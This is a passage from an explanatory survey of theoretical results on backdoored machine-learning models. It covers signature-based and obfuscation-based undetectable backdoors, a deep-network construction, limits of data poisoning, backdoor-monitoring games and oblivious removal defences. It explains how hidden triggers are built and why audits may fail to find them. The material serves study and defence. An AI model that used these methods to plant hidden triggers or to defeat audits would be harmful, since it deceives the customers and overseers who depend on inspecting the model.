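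The company could make the model approve any application with a certain password in those digits. But anyone who read the model's code could find the password, and anyone who saw an application containing it could copy it into another.

The company avoids both problems with a digital signature. It keeps a secret key that produces signatures, and builds the matching public key, which can only check them, into the model. The backdoored model then handles each application as follows:

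1. It separates the main content from the unimportant details.
2. It checks whether the details form a valid signature for the main content.
3. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. If not, it gives the original model's answer.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Designers of signature schemes typically aim for the best known forgery method to need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. The bank therefore can't find the backdoor by black-box testing, however cleverly it chooses the inputs. The construction works on any model, and it leaves accuracy unchanged because an ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by chance.

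Each signature is valid for only one application. A bank with records of a thousand triggered applications couldn't create another, and a filter that blocked those thousand signatures wouldn't block a new one. The records would still be useful evidence, because if the bank replayed a triggered application with one unimportant digit changed, the signature would become invalid and the approval might disappear.

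Further training may not remove the backdoor, because this kind can survive it. Adding small random changes to every input would usually break the signature, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who expects this defense can hide the signature in larger changes.

The theorem covers only black-box testing. A defender who can read the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures.

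### Backdoors in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple networks, even white-box access is not enough to detect a backdoor. One example is a random-feature model, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the next layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the model honestly on the customer's data. Even if the customer inspects the weights, the training data and the random numbers, they have no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

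The proof shows that a working detector could also be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one type of random-feature model, this problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, the task of telling random points from points that follow a hidden regular pattern in one direction. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network.

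The result also limits what a customer can learn from testing a model's robustness. An attacker could build a model in which a tiny change to any input flips the answer, yet nobody could efficiently distinguish it from a model that resists all such changes.

These white-box constructions have only one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides. A customer using that model would have a robustness problem, but the attacker's secret would add little to it.

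### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might have honest reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

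The construction needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. An attacker can add a backdoor during this process, and a buyer who has all the weights can't tell it is there. As with signatures, seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The paper also describes a version for language models that hides the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

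Such constructions require an enormous amount of computation. Bogdanov and colleagues call them far from practical and point out that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own as purely theoretical. For now, a buyer can avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models.

### A deeper network, and a backdoor that leaves almost no trace

Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem, from July 2026, needs no obfuscation and covers networks with many layers. The network must meet three conditions:

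- **A random first layer.** It multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix of random weights to produce a much smaller number of outputs, m. Training leaves this matrix alone.
- **Well-behaved later layers.** They can't stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs too much. The technical term is bi-Lipschitz.
- **Whole-number inputs from a limited range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

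The attacker first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then chooses the rows of the matrix so that each one nearly cancels when multiplied by z. For example, let z be (1, −1, 1, 1) and let one row be (0.8, 1.1, −0.5, 0.801). Their product is 0.8 − 1.1 − 0.5 + 0.801 = 0.001. If the attacker adds z to an input, every entry changes by 1, but this row's output changes by only 0.001. The same holds for every row A of the matrix and every input x:

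A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers then receive almost the same numbers, so the final outputs are almost the same too.

The theorem uses the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models to measure how well the backdoor is hidden. This distance is the most that any test's alarm rate could differ between the two, and it is of order √(m/n). Compared with an outsider who has all the weights but not z, the attacker can bring the outputs of two different inputs closer together by a factor that grows as 2^(n/m).

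If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring the hidden factors. If half of all models had the backdoor, even a test with unlimited computing power would be right only 55% of the time. Again ignoring the hidden factors, the attacker's advantage is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before dividing by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by a factor for the later layers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so a real system would round away most of the advantage. But two outputs that agree to seven digits are close enough for most attacks.

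The tampering leaves so little trace because an honest random matrix almost certainly has such lists too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. The chance that a random row gives a result within κ√n of zero is roughly κ when κ is small, so the chance that all m rows do is about κᵐ. The expected number of suitable lists is therefore

2ⁿ × κᵐ

which is at least 1 as long as κ is no smaller than 2^(−n/m). The attacker knows one of these lists because the attacker chose it before making the matrix. An outsider would have to find one among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and the theorem assumes that no efficient method can come close.

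The backdoor does leave a slight trace. If an auditor squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up, the total for a clean matrix of this size is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The total for a backdoored matrix is about 100 lower on average. A test based on this difference would be right about 51% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the auditor would need about 2,200 models, each with a freshly drawn matrix, and would need to know that they were either all clean or all backdoored.

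The attacker gets pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. This could matter in a system that compares faces or searches for banned images, where false or missed matches do harm. The theorem doesn't let the attacker choose the output, and it doesn't cover a language model that runs a command when its input contains a certain phrase. Language models fail the first condition because their first layer is normally trained. Even an ordinary image classifier may fail the second, because it has to reduce its results to a few classes.

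The team ran only small experiments. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs on pictures of clothing. At that size, √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted list brought the result to around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03 to 0.13. But these backdoors were much stronger than the theorem allows, so the proof of undetectability does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but leave the question open.

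The constructions depend on different hardness assumptions. The signature construction needs only a secure signature scheme. If someone found a fast algorithm for the relevant lattice problems, the 2022 proof based on Continuous Learning With Errors would no longer rule out a detector. Bogdanov and colleagues' distance result would still hold, because it applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. However, outsiders might then also be able to find colliding inputs, and the attacker could lose the advantage.

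### What poisoning cannot hide

All these attackers control more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison the data has no equivalent way to hide.

Kaneko calls the secret rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, V. It gives 1 for a trigger and 0 for anything else. The attacker uses V to label the training examples, pairing the triggers with the payload and the others with normal answers. Kaneko's lemma is that any training procedure that successfully installs a backdoor in this way is also a method for learning V. The proof is short:

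1. Take a set of examples labelled by V and run the attacker's training procedure on them.
2. Give the finished model a new input and see whether the payload appears.
3. Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

This procedure uses V only through the labels, so it counts as learning from examples. The rule it learns is wrong on exactly the inputs where the backdoor is wrong. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of them and fires wrongly on 2% of the rest. The learned rule is then wrong on 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.3% of inputs.

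If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by running the same training. An efficient poisoning attack therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as one that depends on a well-designed cryptographic key.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks on ordinary text. The defender trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or not. The table shows how accurately each side separated triggers from other inputs; guessing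 would score 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of the hard rule's training examples, but only because they had memorised them. With 16 numbers, the rule is too small to be cryptographically secure, so although the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn it, other methods might.

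The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the defender already has as many labelled triggers as the attacker, and that these are typical of the attacker's. Defenders usually lack such a set, and even one trigger would already let them confirm the backdoor. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The result is most useful after an attack, when the logs contain triggered inputs and the operator wants to block new ones. A developer who recognises the payload and has kept the training data could also get labelled triggers by searching the data for the payload.

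Kaneko tried to avoid relying on the assumption by using PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model to label them. Each rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

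Khilar regards the method that reads trigger tokens from a fine-tuned model's weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. The method needs no labelled triggers, but it has no proof, and Khilar's own adaptive attacks defeated it.

### Which models a monitor can defend

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a monitor can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They set this up as a game about models that answer yes or no:

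1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger, but differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

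The defender can read the model's full description. The trigger must be chosen at random in step 2, because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and backdoored models interchangeable.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Consider models that say yes to every number above some threshold. They can label a single number either way, but with two numbers they can't say yes to the smaller and no to the larger, so d is 1. Ignoring a constant factor, the best chance of winning is

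1 − d × ε

or one half if that is larger. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can win about 99.9% of the time. If it affects one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. Rare backdoors are easier to defend against here because the defender already has the suspicious input and doesn't have to search for it.

The defender wins by training replacement models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers, then comparing their majority answer on the suspicious input with the suspect model's. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing any that the attacker changed. Most of the replacements therefore learn the unaltered behaviour, and the defender raises an alarm if the two answers differ.

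This strategy can take exponentially long, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. They show that any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. For circuits of any practical size, which can imitate neural networks, they prove that no efficient defence works in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and basic cryptography are secure. The attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, changes one of them, and obfuscates the result, so the changed output looks no more unusual than the correct one. This rules out a fast monitor that works for every possible network, but ordinary training may never produce the networks that defeat such a monitor.

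Decision trees show that defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, each question halves the chance of reaching a particular leaf, so a leaf k questions deep receives 1/2ᵏ of the inputs. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40. In the honest tree, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching any leaf at depth 20 or more, because there are at most 1,000 such leaves and each receives at most about one input in a million. The trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly deeper than 20. The defender only has to count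 the questions asked, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

No similar shortcut is available for large language models, where nobody knows what would play the part of an unusually deep leaf.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without recognising its trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their methods need only black-box access and work even on backdoors that no detector can find, but only for certain tasks.

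For example, suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs and may have a backdoor on the question 37 + 58. To avoid asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 64, and asks for 37 + 64, which is 1, and 58 − 64, which is 94. The user then asks for 1 + 94 and gets 95, the right answer, without giving the program the question that could trigger the backdoor. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats the process with about 100 different random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

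A similar method works when the true answers lie close to a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two answers to the suspicious input. If the points are 2 and 3 steps away and the answers are 10 and 13, the answer at the suspicious input should be 4, whatever the model outputs there. The defender repeats this and takes the median, in case some of the points are backdoored. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning the line from scratch would need more data for each added variable. But extending the line magnifies small errors, by a factor roughly proportional to the number of variables. A refined version magnifies them less if the noise in the true answers is not malicious.

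Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for polynomials, and another that produces an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. The second method uses the suspect model only to find which patterns in the input matter, then uses trusted data to measure their effects. The clean model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

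The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate on average, but generally has to assume that the task has the mathematical form the method requires. The method lets the attacker choose any model and any trigger, but assumes the attacker doesn't control the true answers. This is almost the reverse of Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random. A credit score might be close enough to linear for the method to work, but nobody has shown anything similar for writing an email or running commands.

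### Which attackers these theorems cover

Someone who posts poisoned documents online or supplies a poisoned dataset usually controls only the training examples. The undetectability theorems don't apply to this attacker, but Kaneko's lemma usually does. The lemma covers only secrets that enter through the labels, so it doesn't apply if the attacker designs the training inputs around a secret key. A backdoor planted through training data may still be very hard to find in practice.

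In the 2022 paper, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. If the customer can only send inputs and read outputs, the signature construction applies to any model, including a language model. If the customer receives the weights, the white-box theorems described here cover only random-feature networks, obfuscated networks and networks that meet Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions. Related work is moving towards ordinary models. Khilar cites a 2026 construction for pretrained image classifiers, and Kaneko cites a 2024 one that writes cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

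The customer can block some of these attacks by controlling the randomness. In the white-box constructions for random-feature networks, and in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, the attacker tampers only with how the random weights are drawn. A customer can prevent this by supplying those weights and checking that the finished model still contains them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer could also prove that it had followed an agreed procedure. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training, and it wouldn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

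An intruder who edits a stored model could in principle add a signature check to it. Under the theorems, the backdoored model looks like one that honest training might have produced, but it still differs from the owner's original, so checking it against a trusted hash of the original will still reveal the change.
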